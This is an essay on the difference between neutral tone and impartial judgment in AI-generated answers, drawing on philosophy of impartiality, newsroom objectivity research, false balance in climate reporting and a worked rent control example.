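# Neutral tone and impartial judgment in AI-generated text

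## What separates sounding neutral from being impartial?

A text written by an AI system can be neutral in tone without being impartial in judgment, and vice versa. These systems are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request. Developers train them on immense collections of human writing, which *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes as ranging from laws and religious teachings to fiction and ordinary conversation. People use the models both to look things up and to judge. For example, a manager may want a summary of a dispute between two employees, a teacher may want grades for thirty essays, and a patient may want to know whether the evidence supports a treatment. The term "AI-generated judgment" covers summaries, assessments of evidence, grades, rankings and recommendations. Summaries count because they all leave something out, and choosing what to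 leave out is a judgment.

Much AI-generated text reads as calm and balanced. It weakens claims with hedges such as "may", "some argue" and "the evidence is mixed", attributes opinions to the people who hold them, and gives each side a paragraph. *Surface neutrality* means features of this kind, the wording and form that make a text seem to take no side. A reader can check for them from the text alone. *Substantive impartiality* means reaching a judgment in a way that does not depend, in a stated respect, on which of the parties concerned the judgment helps or harms. A single reply is not enough to check this, because the reader would also need to know what verdict the model would have given if the parties had changed places.

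Research on AI often treats sounding neutral and being impartial as the same thing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit, gave language models an eight-part definition of neutrality to use in assessing encyclopedia articles. Some parts concern wording, such as an even tone and the absence of judgemental language, while others concern substance, such as covering significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe views. If one rating covers all eight parts, an even-toned article with lopsided coverage can score the same as a fair article written in harsh language. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) equates political neutrality with impartiality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no system fully achieves it.

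AI companies recognise that a politely worded reply can still be partial. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts what a reply emphasises, excludes or implies as possible bias, along with any opinion it states. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that selective emphasis and technically true statements can create a false impression, and both can do so without loaded words. Readers need to know the subject to spot them. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) contrast a novice who judges a medical answer by its tone or length with a clinician who checks whether it gets the urgency right and matches its confidence to the evidence.

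### Impartial toward whom, and in what respect?

The account of impartiality above follows the philosopher Bernard Gert. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised 2026) adopts as its starting point, has three blanks to fill in: an agent A, a respect R and a group G. In slightly simplified wording:

> A is impartial in respect R toward group G if and only if A's actions in respect R do not depend on which members of G gain or lose by them.

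Calling someone "impartial" without specifying the respect (R) and the group (G) is like calling someone "taller" without saying than whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and impartial among the candidates for the job. These practices are very different, since merit should determine who gets the job but not which child gets care. She is not impartial between her own children and everyone else's, and few people would want her to be. The respect matters as much as the group. Gert's encyclopedia article *Impartiality* (1996, updated 2005) describes a teacher who grades all her students' exams impartially but favours boys when she calls on people in class.

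Whether a model that grades essays is impartial depends on which groups are being compared and which part of its output is being judged. Its marks might be impartial between boys and girls but not between native speakers and second-language writers, and its written comments might be warmer for one sex than the other. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the word "bias" in *From Bias to Positionality*. They observe that bias is always relative to some standard, which people who use the word often leave out.

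Gert's definition also departs from the common idea that impartiality means treating like cases alike. He imagines a baseball umpire who changes his strike zone, the area through which a pitch must pass to count against the batter, every three innings. The umpire stays within the accepted readings of the rules and doesn't care which team gains. Gert calls him a bad umpire because he is inconsistent, but considers him impartial between the teams. Language models can also be inconsistent, giving different answers to the same request. Fisher and colleagues note that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular instance. On Gert's definition, a model whose grades vary at random is unreliable but not partial, although the variation may still harm a student who gets a low grade.

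Two umpires can both be consistent and impartial between the teams and still call some borderline pitches differently, within the rules. One may prefer high-scoring games, which helps batters, while the other prefers low-scoring games, which helps pitchers. Where to draw the strike zone is then a *contestable judgment*, a choice on which informed, reasonable people differ. AI-generated judgments involve many choices like this, including how many trials are enough before "may work" becomes "works", and whether an assessment of a cancer treatment should count months of survival or quality of life. Either measure can be even-handed toward one group, such as two drug companies, and still favor some members of another, such as patients who care more about the outcome it counts.

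Impartial people can rank harms such as death, pain and disability differently, so a contestable judgment is not necessarily a sign of partiality. Gert argues that if impartial people always agreed, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would show that at least one justice was partial, assuming that all of them knew the relevant facts and were of sound mind. But a contestable judgment should be disclosed, because an even tone can make it look like a plain report of the facts, and a reader who would have chosen differently needs to know that there was a choice.

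### Four standards that people confuse

Someone who complains that an AI answer "isn't neutral" may have any of these standards in mind:

- Equal treatment of the sides: each side gets the same space, the same tone and the same number of arguments.
- Proportion to the evidence: each claim gets the coverage and the confidence that the evidence for it warrants.
- Indifference to who benefits: the judgment would be the same whichever party it helped, which is Gert's standard.
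- Acceptance by all sides: people who disagree about the issue all approve of the answer, which is close to how Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define political neutrality.

On many questions an answer can meet all four standards at once, which is probably why people treat them as interchangeable. It can't when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose a user asks whether climate change is occurring. A model could write one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", equal in length and courtesy, and close by noting that people disagree. This treats the sides equally but badly misrepresents the state of the evidence. Or the model could state that climate change is occurring and briefly mention the doubters, with the reasons their case fails. Keeping the answer in proportion to the evidence in this way means treating the sides unequally. More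 careful wording can't satisfy both standards, because equal treatment requires the answer to make unequal evidence look equal.

The two-paragraph answer is an example of *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Critics have long found this fault in newspaper reporting on climate. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that a model can score well on a political compass test, a questionnaire that places the respondent on a political map, and still present false balance on settled questions. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only questions about values. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. This restriction suits their study but is harder to keep to in ordinary use, where a question about carbon taxes soon turns into one about how such taxes affect emissions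 and prices.

Moral philosophy has an older version of this conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal, which takes account of each person's rights, claims and deserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court that sends every accused person to jail for a year, guilty or innocent. The court treats them all equally but not as equals, because it ignores evidence that should affect how it treats each of them.

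A model can be indifferent to who benefits from its judgments and still judge in proportion to the evidence. When it reports lopsided evidence as lopsided, it damages one side's cause, but the damage plays no part in the judgment if the model would have reported equally strong evidence for the other side in the same way. Indifference is a much weaker requirement than proportion to the evidence, though. A parent who has repeatedly promised an heirloom to one son, and then tosses a coin between him and his brother, uses an impartial procedure but wrongs the son who had the promise. A model that graded essays by coin toss would be impartial among students in the same way. So a finding that a model is impartial, in some respect and toward some group, does not show whether its judgments are any good.

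Acceptance by all sides does not always coincide with the other three. People sometimes reject an accurate answer because it goes against them, and sometimes accept an answer because it takes no position. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty, even though all sides might well approve of them.

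### Neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas about what makes a life worth living. That debate produced distinctions that are useful for AI as well. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, sets out three:

- A state breaks *neutrality of aim* when it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
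- It breaks *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgment about the value of a particular conception.
- It breaks *neutrality of effect* when the policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to produce a matching change for its rivals.

A government that promotes one church because it thinks the church's teaching is true breaks all three principles of neutrality. If officials have no view on the teaching and promote the church only because they expect this to keep the civil peace, their justification is neutral, but their aim still includes the success of one religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses this case to explain why some defenders of neutrality no longer think a neutral justification is enough.

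Neutrality of effect has the opposite defect, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish, since people are free to leave them. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. Patten prefers a fourth notion, neutrality of treatment, which is judged by what the state puts in rather than by the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many softball players use it, but the few cricketers can never raise a side. The rule accommodates both sports equally, even though its effects are very unequal.

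For a language model, the relevant aims are those of the people who build or deploy it. A shop, for example, might instruct its assistant to rank the shop's own products first. The justification is the set of reasons the answer gives. The effect is who ends up better or worse off, and the philosophers' doubts apply here too. An accurate summary of a failed drug trial hurts the manufacturer and helps its competitors, but the summary should not be changed to offset that.

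The aims of companies and governments are hard to observe. Fisher and colleagues make this point about intent, and add that consequences are too uncertain to assess with confidence. Some political philosophers respond by applying the test to the reasons officials give in public. This helps less with a language model, because its stated reasons are also generated text, and a respectable reason can accompany a ranking that something else produced. Gert's standard doesn't require knowing anyone's aims or trusting the stated reasons. By that standard, a system is partial if its verdict changes depending on who stands to gain, even if the system has no aims.

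### Tone and judgment vary independently

An invented case shows all the combinations. A landlord has kept a tenant's deposit to pay for cleaning, the tenant says she had the flat cleaned herself, and a model has to assess whose account the evidence supports. The group is landlords and tenants, and the respect is how much proof the model requires of each.

| Tone and judgment | The model's reply | How the model reached it |
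|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, partial judgment | "The landlord's account appears somewhat better supported." | It required receipts from the tenant and accepted the landlord's word. |
| Neutral tone, impartial judgment | "The landlord's account appears somewhat better supported." | It required receipts from both, and only the landlord had them. |
| Blunt tone, impartial judgment | "The tenant's story is worthless." | It required receipts from both, and only the landlord had them. |
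| Blunt tone, partial judgment | "The tenant's story is worthless." | It required receipts from the tenant and accepted the landlord's word. |

The two calm replies are identical, and so are the two blunt ones. A tenant who receives the calm reply cannot tell from it whether she lost under the rule applied to her landlord or under a stricter one. The blunt reply is rude and overstates what a missing receipt can prove, but she can learn no less from it about how the model treated the two parties.

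## What did sociologists find when they studied objectivity in newsrooms?

Newspaper reporters were writing calm, attributed, two-sided prose long before language models did, and sociologists have observed them at work. Gaye Tuchman argues that reporters follow certain routines because doing so lets them claim to be objective, in *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of her 1972 article "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual". These routines do not necessarily make the resulting stories objective.

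Tuchman worked as a participant observer, spending long periods among the staff of a big-city daily with a circulation of about 250,000. The staff knew she was a sociologist. She asked as few questions as possible and took notes on how they judged one another's work. Editors gave many reasons for disliking a story but none for liking one, so she inferred what they considered a good story largely from their complaints. Her article draws on ten stories, nine from her field notes and one from a book about journalism. Evidence of this kind can show how a routine works, but not how common it was at other papers.

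### What reporters needed protection from

A reporter at the paper usually had less than a day to learn the background to a story, gather the facts and write them up. The text then passed through a chain of editors, and each person had to guess what the next would accept. When a senior editor disliked something already in print, the reprimand was passed down to the reporter. When an edition ran late, the paper paid drivers and printers overtime, and readers who couldn't find it on the newsstand bought a rival. Libel suits were rare but expensive, and staff had to leave their work to testify.

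Reporters could not check every fact. If they had taken nothing on trust, they would have had to call a couple's house their "alleged home" and the guest of honour a woman who "claims to be their aunt". They verified what they could, for example by phoning a records office, and used other procedures when they couldn't.

Tuchman calls these procedures rituals, a term she takes from the sociologist Everett Hughes. A ritual is a routine that has little or only tangential bearing on the goal it is meant to serve, and people often follow it compulsively. Even the best method anyone knows may be a ritual, as when eighteenth-century doctors bled patients to cure a fever. A ritual is *strategic* when people use it to head off an attack or deflect criticism, and she compares journalists who invoke their objectivity to peasants who wear garlic against evil spirits. The definition doesn't require bad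 faith, since the doctors meant to cure their patients.

### Both sides, evidence, quotation marks and labels

Suppose a Democratic senator claims that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline and may never be able to. But he can establish that the senator said it, and reporters treat that as a fact even if the claim itself is false. If he printed only that, the paper could be accused of favouring the Democrats, so he asks the Republican secretary of defense, who calls the claim false. The reporter can't verify the denial either, but he now has both sides of the story and can leave the reader to decide who is telling the truth.

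In Tuchman's example, the secretary then accuses the senator of playing politics with defence, a Democratic military chief replies that the administration is endangering the country, a peace campaigner accuses both parties of neglecting diplomacy, and a government spokesman calls the campaigner a communist sympathiser. After days of coverage, the reader has heard from five people and still doesn't know whether the missile programme is behind. Tuchman thinks this invites readers to pick whichever version they already favoured. The sides may also get unequal attention, because an accusation makes better news than a denial and so tends to go nearer the top. Senator Joseph McCarthy was skilled at exploiting this.

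Reporters can sometimes find evidence to support a description. An assistant managing editor asked for more objective obituaries after reading one that called the dead man a "master musician". He asked how anyone knew the man hadn't been a hack in the town band. Someone pointed out that, a few paragraphs down, the obituary mentioned that he had played with John Philip Sousa, the composer of marches, and the editor was satisfied. On another occasion, a reporter complained that an article about "communist propaganda" named none of the publications concerned. Tuchman replies that facts have to be interpreted. Marx's *Das Kapital* would have seemed to justify the word "communist" only because newsmen associated the book with communism and not simply with economic theory. Her objection has less force here than elsewhere, though, because readers can dispute the label only if they see the titles.

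Reporters can abuse quotation marks by getting sources to state the reporters' own opinions. One reporter interviewed a minister who had gone with a group to see a federal attorney about the killing of black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. The minister gave a long answer, the reporter asked whether he was, in short, dissatisfied, and the minister ended by calling the attorney's attitude cruel. The reporter later explained that he had wanted such a statement so that he wouldn't have to call the attorney cruel himself. Boing Boing's *Jay Rosen* (2011) quotes the journalist Peter Goodman, who used the phrase "laundering my own views" for a later form of this habit, in which a reporter calls someone at a think tank to get the opinion he needs.

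In the most striking case, a reporter covering an anti-draft march used quotation marks, a device for keeping his opinions out of the paper, to get them in. He sympathised with the marchers and knew that his editors did not. He put quotation marks around praise for the march's success, the name "New Left" and a line about building an America that its people need not be ashamed of. The words came from speeches at the march, though the story didn't identify the speakers. The editors took the marks as a sign that he was keeping his distance, since quotation marks around a group's name can cast doubt on its legitimacy. They praised his work to one another and kept sending him to demonstrations, which Tuchman thinks they would have stopped doing had they noticed his sympathies.

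The newspaper also used the label "news analysis" to print reporters' interpretations of events among the ordinary news. In Tuchman's two years of research, the hardest question for journalists to answer was how news analysis differed from objective news. One editor talked around the question for ten minutes before saying that the difference lay in the number and degree of unsupported value judgments, but he couldn't say how many were too many. He also admitted that readers took the label to mean serious, considered work, while editors used it to set apart material that might not be true.

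### Why the lead is the weak point

By convention, a news story opens with its most important information, the *lead*, and gives the rest in descending order of importance. A reporter can't claim that anyone else chose the lead, whereas for the other procedures he can point to something besides his own opinion, such as the secretary's statement, the musician's time playing with Sousa, or the minister's use of a particular word.

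A reporter can partly defend his choice of lead by saying that he followed the list of who, what, when, where, why and how, and put the most material facts first. But the list doesn't establish which facts are most material. One reporter at an anti-draft march led with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards on display, which he considered the plain facts. A rival paper led with a violent incident. He called that story biased because all but two or three of the thousands present had behaved peacefully. The rival story's writer could have answered that the violence was the most material fact of the day. Both stories could be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with opposite impressions of the march.

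A reporter who has to defend a lead can only appeal to "news judgment", his professional sense of what is important or interesting. Tuchman traces this sense to journalists' experience of institutions and to what most of them take for granted. When the paper's political writer reported in 1968 that President Johnson had come out of the New Hampshire primary badly damaged, an editor cut the claim because his knowledge of politics led him to believe that a sitting president controls his party. The writer had also bet him that Johnson would drop out of the race. The editor dismissed this as wishful thinking, but Johnson dropped out that March. John F. Kennedy, as a novice reporter after the Second World War, received a furious message from his employers for correctly predicting that Winston Churchill's party would lose the British election.

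News judgment is sometimes right. Editors at the same paper refused to run a father's tearful denial that he had let his daughter die through neglect, partly because the police had stopped answering questions about him, which suggested they were preparing a charge. The editors may well have been right. But readers can't tell whether such a hunch is sound, because the paper doesn't print it.

Tuchman concludes that the procedures can be evidence that a reporter tried to be objective, but not that he succeeded. They produce surface neutrality, in the previous section's terms. She leaves open whether doctors, lawyers and other professionals use the word "objectivity" in the same defensive way, and whether the procedures make readers trust the news more.

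### Was objectivity ever more than self-protection?

Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, thinks that self-protection is not enough to explain why American journalists adopted objectivity. Journalists everywhere have reasons to want rules that shield them from critics, yet journalists in Germany, China and Cuba work by different rules. He treats objectivity as a norm, a moral rule that people state openly and blame one another for breaking, and asks why American journalists began to state it.

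Schudson questions the common explanation that the telegraph made reporting objective. According to this explanation, wire services sold the same reports to papers of every party, which taught reporters a terse, factual style. He finds it hard to reconcile with the best data for it, a study of Wisconsin newspapers' coverage of presidential campaigns. Between 1852 and 1880, the share of stories that came by wire rose from zero to 47 percent, but the measured bias did not fall. It fell sharply by 1884, when the share reached 89 percent, but in that year many prominent Republican papers around the country had deserted their party's candidate. Schudson also doubts that neutrality was good for business, since some of the best-selling papers of the period were fiercely partisan.

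Schudson's own explanation centres on the 1920s. Reporters had become a distinct occupation with its own techniques, such as the interview, and they wanted to set themselves apart from the publicity agents who were feeding stories to the press. Editors wanted rules to keep junior staff in check. The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code at its first convention that required news reports to be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". He notes that foreign correspondents, whom editors could hardly supervise, had more freedom to offer judgments. In the 1930s publishers used the norm against the newsroom union, arguing that a union member couldn't be objective. This history fits Tuchman's account of pressure from above, but Schudson insists that objectivity also became a moral code that reporters believed in, and not just a way to avoid lawsuits.

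Streckfuss (1990), in *Objectivity In Journalism*, goes further in defending objectivity. He searched ethics codes, textbooks and the proceedings of editors' meetings for the word "objective" and seldom found it before the late 1920s. Its main early advocates, the writer Walter Lippmann and the journalism professor Nelson Antrim Crawford, used it to describe a method rather than a tone. They assumed that people are *not* objective. Psychologists had argued that people believe what they want to believe, and wartime propagandists had shown how easy it was to manufacture public opinion. They concluded that reporters should work as scientists do, applying standards of evidence and giving each statement only as much credence as it deserves. A reporter who followed Lippmann would have to go beyond the senator's claim and the secretary's denial and find out about the missile, or tell readers that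 nobody had produced evidence either way.

This defence shows that a few reformers proposed the idea, but not that newsrooms practised it. Streckfuss himself found no full debate of it in the journals he searched. By 1935 a textbook had reduced objectivity to reporters keeping themselves and their opinions out of their stories. Mergers helped this weaker version spread, because a Republican paper that had combined with its Democratic rival needed a style that both sets of readers would accept. The routines Tuchman observed decades later were closer to the textbook's version than to Lippmann's method, so her findings count against the routines but not much against the method.

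Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, calls the routine version of objectivity the "View from Nowhere". In a passage quoted by Gruber (2011), he describes it as a bid for trust, a defence against charges of bias that journalists anticipate, and a claim to an authority that people with declared positions lack. Journalists who adopt it often place themselves between two extremes and treat that position as impartial. In PressThink's *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011), Rosen argues that the profession "went awry" when it began to adopt this stance, though this is an argument rather than a research finding. One problem with the midpoint is that it moves when one party adopts a more extreme position, even if the facts of the dispute have not changed.

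### False balance in climate coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured what the two-sides routine did to a question on which the evidence was lopsided. They read 636 news stories about global warming, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*), and left out editorials and letters. By "bias" they meant a gap between the coverage and the scientific consensus, whatever the politics of the paper. In their sample, 340 stories dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming:

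| How the story treated human causes | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff consider the second row closest to the science of the time. They cite earlier research that describes balance as a substitute for checking whether a claim is valid, which reporters often lack the time and expertise to do. The missile story shows the same substitution, but in the climate case someone had checked the claims. The timing supports their reading, because the number of people willing to dispute the evidence had changed more than the evidence had. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised human causes. Balanced accounts became common in 1990, the year the UN's climate panel published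 its first assessment, as a small group of sceptics became regular voices in the news.

They also looked at coverage of what to do about warming. Of 367 stories, 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to the various options, from voluntary measures to mandatory cuts, and they count this as bias too. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) makes a good objection, that they confuse scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. Whether governments should impose cuts is a contestable judgment that depends partly on how much weight they give to present costs, future harms and individual freedom, so giving several answers equal space needn't be false balance. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about human causes.

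People kept citing the 2004 figures as if they described current journalism long after they were out of date. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that discussed the causes of climate change, 2,397, or 90 percent, reflected the scientific consensus. Another 150, about 6 percent, gave the two views false balance, and 113 denied or played down the human role.

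The two studies aren't directly comparable. McAllister and colleagues left out the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and they included letters and editorials, whose writers have no duty to be balanced. But both studies covered the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the later one false balance appeared in only 6.9 and 3.9 percent of their relevant articles. Changes in the sample are unlikely to explain so large a drop from more than half. At two of the three papers with the least accurate coverage, false balance was no longer the main fault. In Canada's *National Post*, 20 percent of relevant articles denied or minimised human causes, about twice the share that showed false balance, although the paper's difference from the average was only weakly statistically significant (p < 0.1).

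So newspapers could break the habit on this subject without giving up quotes from sceptics. McAllister and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that journalists had begun to quote sceptics while explaining why others reject their view. Such a story can be as calm and as carefully attributed as the ones it replaced.

### From newsroom routines to AI answers

Each of Tuchman's procedures has a close counterpart in the answers of a chatbot, and each counterpart leaves a judgment for someone to make.

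| Newsroom procedure | Counterpart in an AI answer | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims | "Supporters argue ... critics argue ..." | Which positions count as sides, and whether the evidence favours one |
| Supporting evidence | Figures, citations and links | Which evidence to leave out |
| Quotation marks | Views attributed to "experts" or "some people" | Whose views to report |
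| Most material facts first | The opening sentence and the order of points | What matters most |
| "News analysis" label | A note that the answer is general information, not advice | Where description ends and assessment begins |

The lead is the weak point here too. A model summarising the deposit dispute from the previous section could accurately open with either the tenant's missing receipts or the landlord's refusal to return her money. A user can check a figure by following its link, if there is one, but no link supports mentioning the receipts first.

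A chatbot can do worse than a newspaper at attribution, because when it writes that some experts disagree, it may have no particular expert to name. The reporter at the march protected himself by citing real speeches, and an editor could have asked him who gave them.

The analogy is weaker on motive. Tuchman's reporters followed the routines to keep their jobs, stay out of court and avoid their editors' anger, but a model has no career to protect. Its developer does have a reputation to protect and customers of every political persuasion, and it decides what kinds of answer to reward in training and whether to publish tests of its models' political bias. If the calm, two-sided style is a strategy, it is the company's. A model trained on a great deal of news prose might also just be imitating the ritual, without anyone intending it as a defence. The answers alone can't show which explanation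 is right. Tuchman could connect the quotation marks to the reporter's fear of his editors because she was in the newsroom, and few outsiders have had comparable access to the people who shape a model's style.

Chatbot users also lack a check newspaper readers had in 1972. Anyone in the city could buy both papers, see that one led with the crowd and the other with the violence, and realise that somebody had made a choice. A chatbot user typically sees one answer, written for that user alone.

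In another respect, models are much easier to study than reporters, because a researcher can give a model the same facts again with only the parties exchanged. Each test can run in a new session that keeps no trace of the earlier one, and repeating it hundreds of times helps separate a consistent preference from random variation. For example, a researcher could describe a march in *favour* of the draft, with the same number of people and the same two or three fights, and see whether the fights move up into the first sentence. Tuchman had to rely on overheard remarks and on what people chose to tell her, because nobody could repeat the reporter's assignment with only the politics reversed. A real march on the other side would have had a different crowd, different speeches and different police, and the reporter would have remembered the first one.

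## Where do contestable judgments enter a balanced-sounding AI answer?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Does rent control work?" A calm reply of a hundred words, with no false statement in it, still depends on at least eight choices:

1. whether the question is open or settled
2. what "rent control" and "work" mean
3. which outcomes count, and for whom
4. which positions to include
5. which sources to use
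6. how much evidence is enough
7. what to leave out
8. what to put first and last

Every reply a model generates reflects these choices, deliberate or not, just as every news story has a lead even if the reporter gave it little thought.

Some of the best evidence on rent control comes from San Francisco. The city began limiting rent increases in 1979, and in 1994 voters narrowly extended the limits to buildings with up to four apartments built before 1980. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compared tenants in those buildings with tenants in similar buildings from the 1980s, which stayed exempt. Five to ten years later, 18 percent of the tenants from exempt buildings still lived at their 1994 address. The share was 3.5 percentage points higher among covered tenants, who were also 4.5 points more likely to have stayed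 in the city. But some landlords sold to owner-occupiers or redeveloped, and the number of renters in the newly covered buildings fell by 15 percent. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists estimated that this loss of rental housing raised citywide rents by 5.1 percent. That figure comes from a model of how people choose neighbourhoods, so it is less certain than the direct comparisons.

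### What is the question asking?

Fortune (2025) reported that economists "universally" hate rent control, citing a 2012 poll in which just 2 percent of top economists agreed that it had a positive impact. According to the Kent Clark Center, which publishes the poll, the statement concerned "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing". Economists are close to unanimous on that point, so giving both sides equal space would be false balance. But the statement did not cover whether rent limits protect the tenants who already have them. David Autor, one of the economists polled, commented that existing renters benefit from capped prices while new renters have fewer options. Citing the poll as proof that the whole matter is settled therefore answers only part of the user's question.

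The term "rent control" covers several policies. *A visual essay in housing economics* distinguishes the rent freezes of the 1940s from later rules that cap yearly increases, often with exemptions for new buildings. San Francisco caps increases but lets landlords reset the rent between tenants. New York's Rent Guidelines Board has voted to freeze rents on about a million apartments, according to Gupta, a board member. Results from San Francisco may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in New York.

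"Work" is even less definite. It could mean that covered tenants pay less, that a city has more homes people can afford, or that its neighbourhoods stay mixed. In the Kent Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, 32 of the 41 economists who gave an opinion disagreed that a four-year freeze would substantially improve the "availability" of affordable housing. Judith Chevalier, one of the 32, wrote that a freeze might benefit existing renters but that she couldn't see how it would improve availability. She might well have agreed with a statement about security for existing renters.

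### Which outcomes count, and for whom?

Kholodilin's review *Rent Control* (2024) includes 65 studies of rents in controlled homes, 56 of which found that rent control lowered them. It also includes 17 studies of rents in uncontrolled homes, 14 of which found that rent control raised them. A chatbot could cite this review to support either "most studies find lower rents" or "most studies find higher rents". Each statement is true of only one group of homes, but a careless reader will take it as true of all.

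People also disagree about whether some effects are good. Thirteen of 22 studies found that rent control increased home ownership, which, as Kholodilin notes, some people welcome and others don't. Opinions also differ on whether it is good for tenants to move less often. Diamond and colleagues wrote in their published abstract that rent control "limits renters' mobility by 20 percent", and in the working paper's abstract that it made renters nearly 20 percent more likely to stay at their addresses. Both abstracts report the same finding, but tenants sound trapped in the first and secure in the second.

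The published abstract ends with the conclusion that the loss of rental housing probably raised rents, "ultimately undermining the goals of the law". The quoted clause is fair if the goal was affordable housing for anyone who might want to live in San Francisco, but if voters wanted to keep the tenants of 1994 from having to leave, the law partly succeeded. A chatbot that repeats the clause passes on the economists' choice of goal along with their findings, and the name of a leading economics journal makes that choice look like a finding.

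### Positions, sources and standards of evidence

A reply in the form "supporters argue ... critics argue ..." presents only two positions. In *Toward a Rent Freeze for New York City*, Chan, Baiocchi and colleagues (2026) build on the tenant movement's demands and defend a freeze as an immediate way to make housing affordable. Most of the economists in the polls would be on the other side. Diamond and colleagues don't fit neatly on either side, because they suggest that the government could insure tenants against large rent increases instead of making landlords bear the cost. A two-sided reply is likely to leave out their proposal, which might appeal to a reader who wants to protect tenants but worries about housing supply.

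The source an answer cites affects how much readers trust a figure. Kholodilin's counts appear in a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that favours free markets. He also published a peer-reviewed account of the research, *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, in the *Journal of Housing Economics*. A model could truthfully attribute his conclusions to either source, but many readers would believe them less if it cited a free-market think tank.

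A stricter standard of evidence can also change the result. In Kholodilin's review, 12 of the 16 studies of rental supply (75 percent) found that rent control reduced it. Among published studies alone, nine of ten did. Neither count gives a large, careful study more weight than a small one. The standard also affects how strongly to hedge. In the published abstract, the loss of housing "likely drove up market rents", while in the working paper's abstract it caused a 5.1 percent increase, with no hedge.

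A demanding standard of evidence is impartial if it applies equally to findings that help either side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models judge economic evidence evenly. The study tested 20 models on the direction of economic effects that researchers had already established. On politically contested questions, 17 of the models were more accurate when the right answer suited supporters of government intervention than when it suited supporters of free markets. The models' mistakes also leaned toward intervention. These were wrong answers rather than selective ones, and they don't show whether the models held the two sides to different standards of proof. But they suggest that a model may be more likely to make mistakes about rent control where the evidence counts against the policy.

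### What to leave out and what to put first

A short reply has to leave out most of what the San Francisco study found. It could omit the evidence that rent control did most to keep Black and Hispanic tenants in the city, which supports the policy, or the evidence that covered tenants ended up, on average, in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and higher unemployment than comparable tenants did. Diamond and colleagues think the second result arose because landlords tried hardest to remove tenants where rents were rising fastest. Readers who didn't already know the study would not notice either omission.

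*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that when models summarised several articles at once, the summaries were consistently closest in meaning to whichever article came first in the input. Whether an article came second or third made no significant difference. When a chatbot searches the web before it replies, the order of the search results, which the user never sees, may therefore influence the order of the reply and which findings it emphasises. If the tenants' movement comes first, the supply figures might end up in a subordinate clause.

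### Two accurate answers with opposite conclusions

The two replies below are invented, but every figure comes from the San Francisco research.

> Research suggests that rent control helps *tenants stay in their homes*. After San Francisco extended it to small apartment buildings in 1994, covered tenants were almost 20 percent more likely than similar tenants to be living at the same address five to ten years later. The estimated effect on staying in the city was largest for Black and Hispanic tenants. Economists estimate the total benefit to covered tenants at about $2.9 billion. Some landlords converted or redeveloped their buildings, and the effects may differ in other cities.

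> Research suggests that rent control reduces *the supply of rental housing*. After San Francisco extended it to small apartment buildings in 1994, the number of renters in those buildings fell by about 15 percent as landlords sold to owner-occupiers or redeveloped. The upgraded buildings tended to attract people with higher incomes. Economists estimate that higher rents across the city cost tenants a total of about $2.9 billion. Some existing tenants did benefit, and the effects may differ in other cities.

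The italics mark the choice in each reply that most shapes the reader's conclusion. The first reply's standard for judging the policy is what happened to people who already had an apartment, and the second's is how much rental housing was left for everyone else. Both replies are calm and hedged, and both end with a concession to the other side. Yet most people would conclude that rent control works if they read only the first, and that it doesn't if they read only the second.

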